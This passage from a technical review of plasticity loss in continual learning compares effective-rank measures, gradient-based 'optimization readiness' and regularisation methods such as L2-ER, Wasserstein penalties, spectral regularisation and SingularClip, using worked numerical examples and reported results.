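In the stuck network, each of the first *n* − 2 inputs activates one unit of its own, and the last two inputs activate none. All the output weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input, which is correct except on the last two. Those two errors produce no gradient in either layer, because no unit is active on those inputs. The gradient is therefore zero for every example, and training never changes the weights, whatever the learning rate or batch size. The network's gain is 0 for every *k*, yet its feature matrix has *n* − 2 equal nonzero singular values,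 which gives an entropy rank of *n* − 2 out of a possible *n*.

The comparison network also has zero output weights, but each first-layer weight is randomly set to √(2/*n*) or −√(2/*n*). Wang and colleagues prove that if the hidden layer is wide enough, one full-batch step of the right size very probably removes almost all the loss. For 100 inputs, a gain of 90% and a probability of 95%, their condition requires about 830,000 hidden units times an unspecified constant.

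### The ranks for 100 inputs

The paper gives no effective ranks for the random network. The following calculation for *n* = 100 is not in the paper, but uses the paper's formula for the expected inner products between the features of different inputs.

A random unit is on for half the inputs, so it is on for both of two given inputs a quarter of the time. The expected inner product of an input's feature vector with itself is therefore twice that of the feature vectors of two different inputs. For 100 inputs, the matrix of these expected products has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, up to a constant factor. This matrix has one eigenvalue of 101 and ninety-nine eigenvalues of 1.

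The singular values of the features are the square roots, 10.05 and 1, and they sum to 109.05. Only the large one has a non-zero logarithm, so the entropy rank is

109.05 / 10.05^(10.05/109.05) ≈ 88.

Under squared error, the final-layer Hessian has the eigenvalues themselves, up to a constant. They sum to 200, which gives

200 / 101^(101/200) ≈ 19.

| Measure | Stuck network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
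| Exact rank of the features | 98 | 100 |
| Threshold rank of the features | 98 | 99 |
| Energy rank of the features | 98 | 98 |
| Entropy rank of the features | 98 | 88 |
| Entropy rank of the final-layer Hessian | 98 | 19 |
| Energy rank of the final-layer Hessian | 98 | 1 |

Both entropy ranks put the networks in the wrong order, and the error is much larger for the final-layer Hessian because squaring the singular values widens the gap between the large one and the rest. Exact rank and threshold rank give the right order, but a rank of 98 out of 100 would not suggest a total failure to learn.

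The large eigenvalue comes from the average activation. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the random features of all the inputs share a strong common direction. Centring the features removes this direction and raises the entropy rank of the random features to 99, while that of the stuck features falls to 97.4. The random features then correctly have the higher rank, but the margin is again too small to be useful.

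The entropy ranks do, however, correctly predict which network would learn more from one stable step on random targets. The step that trains the random network so quickly is about 50 times larger than gradient descent could safely repeat. It works because the two non-zero labels cancel, which leaves no error along the common direction. On random targets, the same step would make the average loss about a hundred times larger. With a step half the safe limit, the random network would remove about 3% of the loss on random targets, while the stuck network, whose singular values are all equal, could remove 98%.

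The stuck network learns faster at first on the average task, as its higher entropy rank suggests, but it learns nothing on the one task in the example. A measure that ignores the labels ranks the networks the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

### What the full Hessian detects

The full Hessian does depend on the labels. When all the output weights are zero, the block for the first-layer weights is zero too. Apart from the final-layer block, only the entries that link each unit's outgoing weight to its incoming weights can remain. For a given unit, these are

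(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is the output for input *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ is its label, and the sum covers only the inputs that switch the unit on. They come from the residual term and show that the unit's incoming weights would start to learn as soon as its outgoing weight moved.

In the stuck network, units respond only to inputs on which the network makes no error, so these cross-layer entries are zero and the full Hessian has rank 98. In the random network, about three quarters of the units respond to at least one of the last two inputs, and each adds two to the rank, so with 1,000 hidden units the exact rank is about 2 × 750 + 98 = 1,598.

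An effective rank may still not reflect the difference between the random and stuck networks. The largest eigenvalue of the random network's full Hessian accounts for about 98% of the sum of squares, so the energy rank is about 77, again lower than the stuck network's rank of 98.

Prakash's condition for successful training would identify the stuck network, because it depends on how much of the error lies in fast directions, and here none of it does. Counting fast directions, as Prakash and colleagues do in their experiments, would not identify it. Counting dead units would, since 902 of the network's 1,000 units would never switch on. But that count would fail for a layer of 980 units made up of ten copies of each of the 98 live units, which would have no dead units but the same entropy rank and the same zero gain.

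Wang and colleagues also construct a two-class example with equally common labels. The feature entropy rank is 98.6 for 100 inputs, but full-batch gradient descent again makes no progress. This failure is less severe because the individual gradients are nonzero and cancel only when averaged. A mini-batch could move the output weights away from zero, after which the first layer could begin to learn. They acknowledge that their proof does not rule this out.

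Both networks are built by hand, and the proofs do not indicate that training would produce them. Zero output weights do occur in practice, since Dohare and colleagues reset the output weights to zero at every task change on Continual ImageNet. Features that are dead on exactly the inputs that matter seem less plausible. The examples prove that high rank does not guarantee learning, but experiments are needed to show how often networks with high rank fail to learn in practice.

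### Optimization readiness

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that uses the gradient on the new task. They call it optimization readiness and define it as

readiness = *S* × *R*, with *S* = ‖*g*‖²/*L* and *R* = ‖*g*‖²/(‖*g*‖² + *V*).

Here *g* is the gradient over the whole task, *L* is the loss, and *V* is the average squared distance between a mini-batch gradient and *g*. *S* is called gradient strength and *R* is called gradient reliability. *R* is the same signal-to-noise ratio that Baveja and colleagues use to limit the step size. If the squared norm of *g* is 1, the loss is 2 and *V* is 9, then *S* is 0.5, *R* is 0.1 and readiness is 0.05.

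The stuck network has no gradient, so its readiness is 0. In the random network with 100 inputs and 1,000 units, strength is 0.1. With batches of one example, reliability is 0.005, because 98 of the 100 examples have no error and contribute no gradient. Readiness is then 0.0005, which is small but correctly ranks the random network above the stuck one.

Readiness comes with a guarantee for one step. Suppose that the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance the weights move, which limits the curvature to β. The previous section's bound on the average change in the loss then applies, with β as the curvature and *V* as the noise. Wang and colleagues drop its factor of ½, which weakens the bound slightly, and divide by the loss. For any η below *R*/β,

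one-step gain ≥ η*S*(1 − ηβ/*R*).

At half the largest permitted step, the right-hand side equals readiness/(4β). In the example above, with β = 10, a step of 0.005 guarantees an average gain of at least 0.00125.

Strength and reliability appear as a product because the step size in the guarantee shrinks when the gradient is noisy. If all networks train with the same very small step size, the one-step gain is close to η*S*, so strength alone should predict the gain about as well as readiness does.

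### Ranking saved networks

Wang and colleagues tested the measures on networks trained on two problems. The Slowly-Changing Regression network had two hidden layers of five units and trained on 1,000 tasks. The Permuted MNIST network had three hidden layers of 100 units and trained on 800 tasks. The researchers did 20 runs per problem and saved the weights at the start and after every fifth task, which gave 201 and 161 checkpoints per run, respectively. They then estimated each checkpoint's gain on held-out tasks by averaging 128 short training runs.

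A measure's score is the share of checkpoint pairs that it puts in the same order as the gain does. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Regression, *k* = 1 | Regression, *k* = 100 | Permuted MNIST, *k* = 1 | Permuted MNIST, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Feature entropy rank | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Feature energy rank | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
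| Kernel energy rank | 0.765 | 0.779 | – | – |
| Hessian energy rank | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

Readiness comes first in every column, but its lead depends on the problem. On the regression problem, it orders nearly all pairs correctly, while feature entropy rank gets three in ten wrong. On Permuted MNIST at *k* = 100, readiness leads by less than three percentage points. It was also high for some Permuted MNIST checkpoints that could barely learn.

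The scoring rule counts a tie as a miss, which puts the whole-number measures at a disadvantage. The last hidden layer of the regression network has only five units, so its energy rank can take very few values. If it took five values equally often, a fifth of the pairs would tie and its score could not exceed 0.8. But entropy rank rarely ties and still scored only 0.698, so ties don't explain readiness's lead.

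Permuted MNIST was a harder test of Hessian rank than the regression problem, where the network was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The Permuted MNIST network had about 100,000 parameters, so Wang and colleagues approximated the Hessian with the gradients of 128 examples. They also used energy rank, which gives small eigenvalues less weight than the threshold rank that Lewandowski and colleagues had used. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence against this version of Hessian rank than against the general idea of counting curved directions. Still, the score falls from 0.821 to 0.717 as *k* rises, which is a bad sign for a measure meant to describe more than the next step.

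The test of readiness was easier than it appears from the scores. The short training runs used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With steps this small, the squared gradient divided by the loss is almost guaranteed by calculus to predict the gain from the first step. The results for *k* = 100 are more informative, but they cover only 400 images (100 batches of four), while each Permuted MNIST task in the training sequence had 10,000. A network could make fast early progress and still finish the task with a high loss.

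Training time may also explain some of the high scores. The gains rose quickly over the first tasks and then declined gradually, so any measure that declined steadily would order many pairs of checkpoints correctly. Ranking the checkpoints by the number of tasks already seen would be an obvious control, but the comparison doesn't include it.

Wang and colleagues then tested the Permuted MNIST checkpoints on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, without training them on it first. They permuted the pixels as before and ranked the checkpoints by one-step gain.

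| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.971 |
| Gradient strength | 0.969 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.965 |
| Gradient reliability | 0.950 |
| Feature entropy rank | 0.889 |
| Feature energy rank | 0.859 |
| Hessian energy rank | 0.852 |
| Share of active units | 0.534 |

The plain squared gradient norm predicts future learning nearly as well as readiness, so the adjustments for loss and noise add little here. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between measures to whether they use the labels, because those that do performed considerably better overall. But the approximated Hessian rank also uses the labels, and it scored below both feature ranks. The best four measures all depend on the size of the gradient, which effective rank discards.

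### Predictions further ahead

The gradient is a much weaker predictor of learning on tasks the network has not yet seen. *Local Redundancy* follows a convolutional network with 5.5 million parameters through Continual ImageNet and correlates several measures with average accuracy over the next ten tasks, after removing what the task number alone predicts. For the squared gradient norm on ordinary task data, the correlation was 0.016. The paper's own proposed measure did best, with a correlation of 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variance. Some pairs of classes are much harder to tell apart than others, so no measure could have predicted these accuracies well. The paper does not give a correlation for effective rank, although its introduction lists effective rank among the measures that did worse.

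The proposed measure needs no labels from future tasks. It is the average squared gradient on synthetic images of random rectangles and circles, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. This equals the trace of the true Fisher on those images, so it measures total curvature rather than the number of curved directions.

The same paper also tests it on a model that forecasts readings from electricity transformers. Across 120 runs, the pretraining checkpoint with the highest value had an average loss of 0.1937 after fine-tuning on a second transformer, compared with 0.1952 for the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Choosing the checkpoint by the loss of a new output layer, trained briefly on labelled data from the second transformer, did better than both, at 0.1918.

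Readiness is also untested for comparing training methods, because Wang's checkpoints for each problem come from the same training procedure. Baveja and colleagues found that the gradient norm shrank in a network with batch normalisation and weight decay, which lost its ability to learn. It shrank even faster in a network with the Wasserstein penalty, which kept that ability. A developer choosing between the two by gradient norm alone would have picked the wrong one. Readiness also takes the loss and the noise into account, so it might avoid this mistake, but the ranking test cannot show whether it does.

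Combining many measures doesn't necessarily help predict future learning. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning better than…*, trained small networks on a sequence of artificial tasks and measured how much a copy of each network improved over 100 updates on a new task. They used 24 runs to fit a linear model that predicted this improvement from 748 features of the network's current state, including ranks, weight norms, gradient norms and the effect of one trial update. On six test runs, the model's typical error was 1.33 times the standard deviation of the improvements in the fitting runs. It may have had too little data, with only 24 runs for fitting.

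Hofmann and Mäder also tested whether a record of earlier training adds anything to these measurements. Adding a compact summary of past tasks and losses made the error 21% larger, with a 90% interval from 92% larger to 8% smaller. A more heavily regularised summary made almost no difference. The summaries did not include earlier values of rank, so a falling rank could still be more informative than a single low one, but the study provides no evidence that it is.

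### The need for labels

Measuring readiness requires labelled examples from the new task, which in continual learning usually arrive only when the task begins. At that point, readiness can help in deciding whether to continue from the current weights, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start afresh. It can't be used to predict problems before then unless the next task resembles one that is already available. Feature rank needs only inputs, which is an advantage even if it predicts less well.

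Once labels are available, training a copy of the network for a few steps is a serious alternative to any indicator. In the main experiment, computing readiness required gradients for 10,000 validation examples and another 512 in small batches. A trial run of 100 steps requires gradients for only 400 examples, plus a measurement of the loss before and after. But a single trial can be noisy. For new tasks that conflicted with the final training task, Hofmann and Mäder found that one measurement had a reliability of 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats, and that averaging three raised it to 0.94.

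Readiness takes less computation when calculated from a small sample. On the regression problem, it remained the best measure with only ten examples and 16 batches of one. On Permuted MNIST, small samples made it less accurate, particularly at larger *k*, and sometimes less accurate than feature ranks computed on all 10,000 images. It still did better than the other measures when they were computed on equally few examples.

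All of Wang's networks are small and learn from labelled data. Language models would be a harder test because the loss of plasticity can be smaller than the differences between tasks. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested their models on Vietnamese more than once per cycle, the models consistently learned it best immediately after English and worst immediately after Japanese. A measure could therefore predict the next gain correctly by detecting the most recent language, without detecting any lasting decline.

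They did find that one quantity, model size, predicts when the decline begins. For a model with *P* parameters, excluding embeddings, they estimate that the decline begins after about 0.000013 × *P*^0.83 tasks of 5 billion tokens each. With their unrounded exponent, the formula gives about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a billion parameters, although the largest model they trained had 314 million. The formula gives the same estimate for every model of the same size, so it cannot be used to tell which of two such models has lost more plasticity.

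## What happens when training is made to keep the rank high

Many quantities change together as a network loses plasticity, so a correlation between rank and performance cannot show which of them causes the loss. Changing the rank deliberately is a better test. If low rank causes the loss, a network whose rank stays high should keep learning.

When learning improves after an intervention raises the rank, the result is still hard to interpret, because no known method changes rank alone. A penalty that keeps features varied may also revive dead units, slow the growth of the weights or change the size of the gradients, and any of these could explain the improvement. The evidence is therefore clearer when an intervention raises the rank and learning still fails.

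### Penalties on feature rank

Lewandowski and colleagues obtained such a failure with a penalty that Kumar and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning. It adds

σ₁² − σ_d²

to the training loss, where σ₁ and σ_d are the largest and smallest singular values of the feature matrix. The penalty is zero only when all the singular values are equal. They applied it to leaky ReLU networks on the 1,280 MNIST images with changing random labels, in 30 runs. Feature rank stayed high and even rose between the fifth and tenth tasks, but the error rose over the same tasks. They conclude that low feature rank is a symptom of a deeper problem.

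The result is good evidence that high feature rank is not enough to preserve plasticity, at least with this activation function. Every task used the same images, which rules out a change of inputs as the reason the feature penalty failed. Such a change can matter because, as Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, the penalty controls the features of the current task's inputs, which may not help with the next task's.

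However, the network can also reduce the penalty just by shrinking its features, since halving every feature cuts the penalty by three quarters without changing any relative measure of rank. Smaller features make the output less sensitive to changes in the output layer's weights, which could itself slow learning.

Prakash and colleagues avoid this by rewarding entropy rank, which doesn't depend on the features' overall size. Their method stores the activations of the fully connected layers over a window of training steps, computes each layer's entropy rank, and then takes a separate gradient step that raises the average. They combine this effective-rank penalty with L2 regularisation, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, and call the combination L2-ER. They also tested each part alone, with these results:

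| Method | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | Incremental CIFAR | Slippery Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Effective-rank penalty alone | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| L2 alone | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| L2 with effective-rank penalty | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Continual backpropagation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept (with L2) |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
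| Spectral regularisation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |

L2-ER, which adds a rank penalty to L2 regularization, is the only method that kept plasticity in all four environments. This is weak evidence about the effect of rank, because L2 alone kept it in all but Continual ImageNet. On Permuted MNIST, L2-ER also gave higher accuracy early on, but that was before plasticity loss would normally appear.

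The Continual ImageNet result is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists L2 alone among the methods that preserve plasticity on this benchmark, and describes a single run in which the effective-rank penalty alone also preserved it. The two selected networks differ in learning rate as well as in the rank penalty, with a rate of 0.001 for L2-ER and 0.0001 for L2 alone. Prakash and colleagues also tried 0.001 with L2 alone, so the tuning was not unfair.

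The effective-rank penalty's failure on its own may also be partly due to how it was tested. In every environment except Permuted MNIST, the step size selected for the penalty when used alone was ten times smaller than in L2-ER, so it may have had little effect on the features. On Permuted MNIST, the default window holds only 100 images, so the penalty could not reward a layer of 1,000 units for using more than 100 directions.

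The penalty requires a singular value decomposition for each layer. With *B* stored rows and *d* units, the number of operations is roughly proportional to the smaller of *Bd*² and *B*²*d*. For 100 rows and 1,000 units, that is about 10 million operations, times a modest constant. An ordinary training step on one image takes about 17 million operations in this network, and the decompositions are needed only once every 100 steps, so the extra time should be small. Prakash and colleagues recommend using the smallest window that gives stable singular values. They have not tested the method on language models, where they expect it would have to be limited to selected layers.

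### What L2 does to the measured rank

Prakash and colleagues include L2 partly because it raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which keeps more of them above the cut-off for a useful direction. The second derivative of λ‖θ‖² is 2λ for each weight and zero for each pair of different weights, so the L2 term adds 2λ to every eigenvalue. Directions in which the task loss is flat therefore have a curvature of 2λ, and if the cut-off is lower than that, they all count towards the epsilon-rank, even though the network has gained no new way to reduce the task loss.

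An L2 term can raise the Hessian's rank while working against the task, as the two-weight network used earlier, with output *ab*, shows. At *a* = *b* = 1 with a target of 3, its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. An L2 term with λ = 0.001 changes them to 2.002 and 0.002, which raises the exact rank from 1 to 2. The eigenvalue that was 0 belongs to the direction (1, 1), in which the network has to move to learn the task. But the L2 term pulls both weights towards zero, and the task requires their product to grow.

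More generally, suppose that the task loss has curvature *s* along some direction in a linear model, and that training starts with a weight of zero there. With the L2 term, the curvature is *s* + 2λ, but training settles at a point where a fraction

2λ/(*s* + 2λ)

of the error remains. If *s* is 0.0001 and λ is 0.001, the curvature is 0.0021 and 95% of the error remains, however long training lasts. For Permuted MNIST, the cut-off calculated earlier was about 0.001 for γ = 0.5. This direction would therefore count as fast, and so would every direction that has no effect on the outputs.

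Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue can also raise relative measures of rank. If a Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 1 and 990 of zero, its threshold rank is 10. Adding 0.002 to all of them raises it to 940.

The remedy is to measure the Hessian of the task loss without the penalty. Lewandowski and colleagues state that they do this throughout. Prakash and colleagues don't specify which loss they used, but the shift is too small to explain their main results. Their selected L2 and L2-ER runs used λ of at most 0.001, so the L2 penalty would add at most 0.002 to each eigenvalue, compared with a cut-off of 0.03. The shift could still matter slightly because they smooth the spectrum. With a smoothing width of 0.01, a shift of 0.002 would raise the number of zero eigenvalues wrongly counted as nonzero on Permuted MNIST from about 3,700 to about 7,100, out of 2.8 million parameters.

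An L2 term shifts every eigenvalue of the Hessian by 2λ, but it can raise the exact rank of the empirical Fisher by at most one, because it adds the same vector, 2λθ, to every example's gradient. The shift therefore cannot explain why the estimated Hessian rank stayed high in the L2 run of Baveja and colleagues while accuracy fell to chance.

L2 also shrinks the network's weights in directions that the task doesn't use, multiplying them by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. With the Permuted MNIST settings, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, this reduces them to about 30% of their size over the 60,000 steps of one task. Over many tasks, this can remove directions altogether, and *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* states that L2 can cause rank collapse. This is consistent with Dohare's finding that L2 lowered feature rank on Permuted MNIST while reducing plasticity loss. L2 probably helps by limiting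 weight growth, despite its effect on feature rank.

### Keeping the initial distribution of weights

The Wasserstein penalty of Lewandowski and colleagues limits weight growth without pulling every weight towards zero. Written out, the penalty for each layer is

Σᵢ (θ₍ᵢ₎ − θ₍ᵢ₎⁰)²,

where θ₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest current weight and θ₍ᵢ₎⁰ is the *i*-th smallest initial weight. Suppose that a layer starts with the weights −1, 0 and 2, and training changes them to 2, −1 and 0. The sorted lists are identical, so the Wasserstein penalty is zero. Regenerative regularisation, which compares each weight with its own initial value, gives 9 + 1 + 4 = 14.

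Both penalties preserved plasticity and Hessian rank on Permuted MNIST, Random Label MNIST, Random Label CIFAR-10 and Continual ImageNet. Their errors were similar on the two MNIST problems, but the Wasserstein penalty gave the lowest error on the other two. It was also less sensitive to penalty strength than regenerative regularisation or weight decay. Feature rank often fell in the regularised networks, as described earlier, so these results favour Hessian rank over feature rank as an indicator of plasticity.

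These results don't show that the higher Hessian rank caused the better learning. The penalty directly controls the size of the weights, and that could have preserved both the curvature and the plasticity. It doesn't control rank, even in the weight matrices. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2, but rearranging its entries into rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) lowers the rank to 1 and leaves the penalty at zero.

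Lewandowski and colleagues do not report training times. The penalty requires sorting each layer's weights at every update and storing a copy of the initial weights. They found that networks with the penalty could learn a task in fewer updates, which may offset some of the extra computation.

### Limiting the largest singular value

Spectral regularisation acts on the singular values of the weight matrices. In *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, the penalty for a layer with weights *W* and biases *b* is

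(σ₁(*W*)² − 1)² + ‖*b*‖⁴,

where σ₁(*W*) is the largest singular value. The weight term is 0 when σ₁ is 1, 9 when it is 2 and 64 when it is 3. The target is 1 because common initialisation schemes keep the singular values of each layer's input-output map near 1, so that signals and gradients neither explode nor vanish.

The paper connects this penalty to rank through the gradients of individual examples. For a hidden layer with *d* units, the rank of the matrix of these gradients is at most *d* times the rank of the next layer's weights. This limit is very loose. With 256 units and 512 examples, the next layer's weights would have to fall to rank 1 before the limit dropped below 512, the highest rank that 512 examples allow. The penalty also does not raise small singular values. At best, it keeps the largest from outgrowing the others. A matrix with singular values 1, 0.001 and 0.001 incurs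 no penalty on its weights, although its entropy rank is only about 1.02.

The method was nevertheless consistently among the best on Tiny ImageNet for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, whether the tasks permuted the pixels, reassigned the labels or added new classes. Its advantage was largest when classes were added. Its results also varied less with regularisation strength than those of the other regularisers. In simulated robot control with 16 gradient updates per environment step, it performed about as well as periodically resetting the whole network, and it learned from less experience in five of seven environments.

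In the random-label experiments, networks without regularisation lost the ability to fit new labels as the largest singular values of their weight matrices grew. Their hidden activations also changed less from one task to the next. These measurements link plasticity to the magnitude of the weights but give little direct evidence about feature or Hessian rank.

The penalty should add little computation, since the paper reports that one step of power iteration per update is enough to estimate σ₁. But Prakash and colleagues found that spectral regularisation roughly doubled training time on Incremental CIFAR. Their default settings for Permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet used ten power-iteration steps per update. If they also used ten on Incremental CIFAR, using fewer might remove much of the extra time.

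### Clipping both ends of the spectrum

Penalizing only σ₁ makes sense if the small singular values stay constant. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* reports that the smallest singular value stayed relatively constant in every architecture tested. Kastner and colleagues found otherwise in a convolutional network trained on Random Label CIFAR, where the ratio of largest to smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. In the first layer, the largest singular value grew only about threefold under weight decay, while the number of directions with very small singular values kept increasing.

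Kastner and colleagues therefore introduced SingularClip. Every *K* training steps, it computes the singular values of each weight matrix, lowers those above *c* to *c*, and raises those below 1/*c* to 1/*c*, leaving the singular directions unchanged. With *c* = 2, the singular values 8, 1, 0.1 and 0.001 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The matrix's entropy rank rises from 1.50 to 3.36, and the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value falls from 8,000 to 4. They prove that no other matrix with singular values in the permitted range is closer to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Clipping should therefore preserve more of what the network has learned than a complete reset.

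SingularClip had higher average online accuracy than all six alternatives tested, including resetting, spectral regularisation and Shrink and Perturb, on each of five sequences of tasks. It also lost little plasticity. Its lead over resetting was largest on Random Label CIFAR and Random Label ImageNet, which were too hard to learn from scratch within one task.

Kastner and colleagues set *K* to the length of a task, so SingularClip clipped exactly when the task changed. This gave it an advantage in the comparison with spectral regularisation, which doesn't use information about when tasks change. In many real applications, nobody knows when the next change will come.

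Clipping can also hurt performance when a network isn't losing much plasticity. In simulated robot control with one gradient update per environment step, an agent without any intervention did better than one with SingularClip. With more updates per step, performance improved much more with SingularClip than without it. Throughout, SingularClip did better than resetting.

Decomposing a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix took 51 milliseconds on an Nvidia L40S graphics card, and a 256 × 256 matrix took 6 milliseconds. This time is negligible in the robot experiments, where roughly 200,000 steps separate the clips. The continual-learning tasks last only 40 to 200 steps, so decomposition takes up a larger share of the training time there. An approximate method reduced the time for the larger matrix to 5 milliseconds, but its rounding errors led to worse performance.

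The most informative experiment clipped singular values only from below, raising the small ones and leaving the large ones alone. Performance was about the same as with no intervention. With *c* = 2, every singular value is at least 0.5 after each clip, so counting those above any cut-off below 0.5 gives full rank. Keeping that count high was therefore not enough to improve performance. Kastner and colleagues attribute the failure to the growing weights. Their networks have normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights, so as the weights grow, each step becomes smaller relative to them.

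Lowering only the large singular values gave strong gains, but clipping both ends of the range did better, so the small values also seem to matter once the large ones are limited. This agrees with Kastner's experiment on freshly initialised networks, described earlier. Both experiments concern the weights, and Kastner and colleagues did not measure whether clipping also raised the rank of the features or the Hessian.
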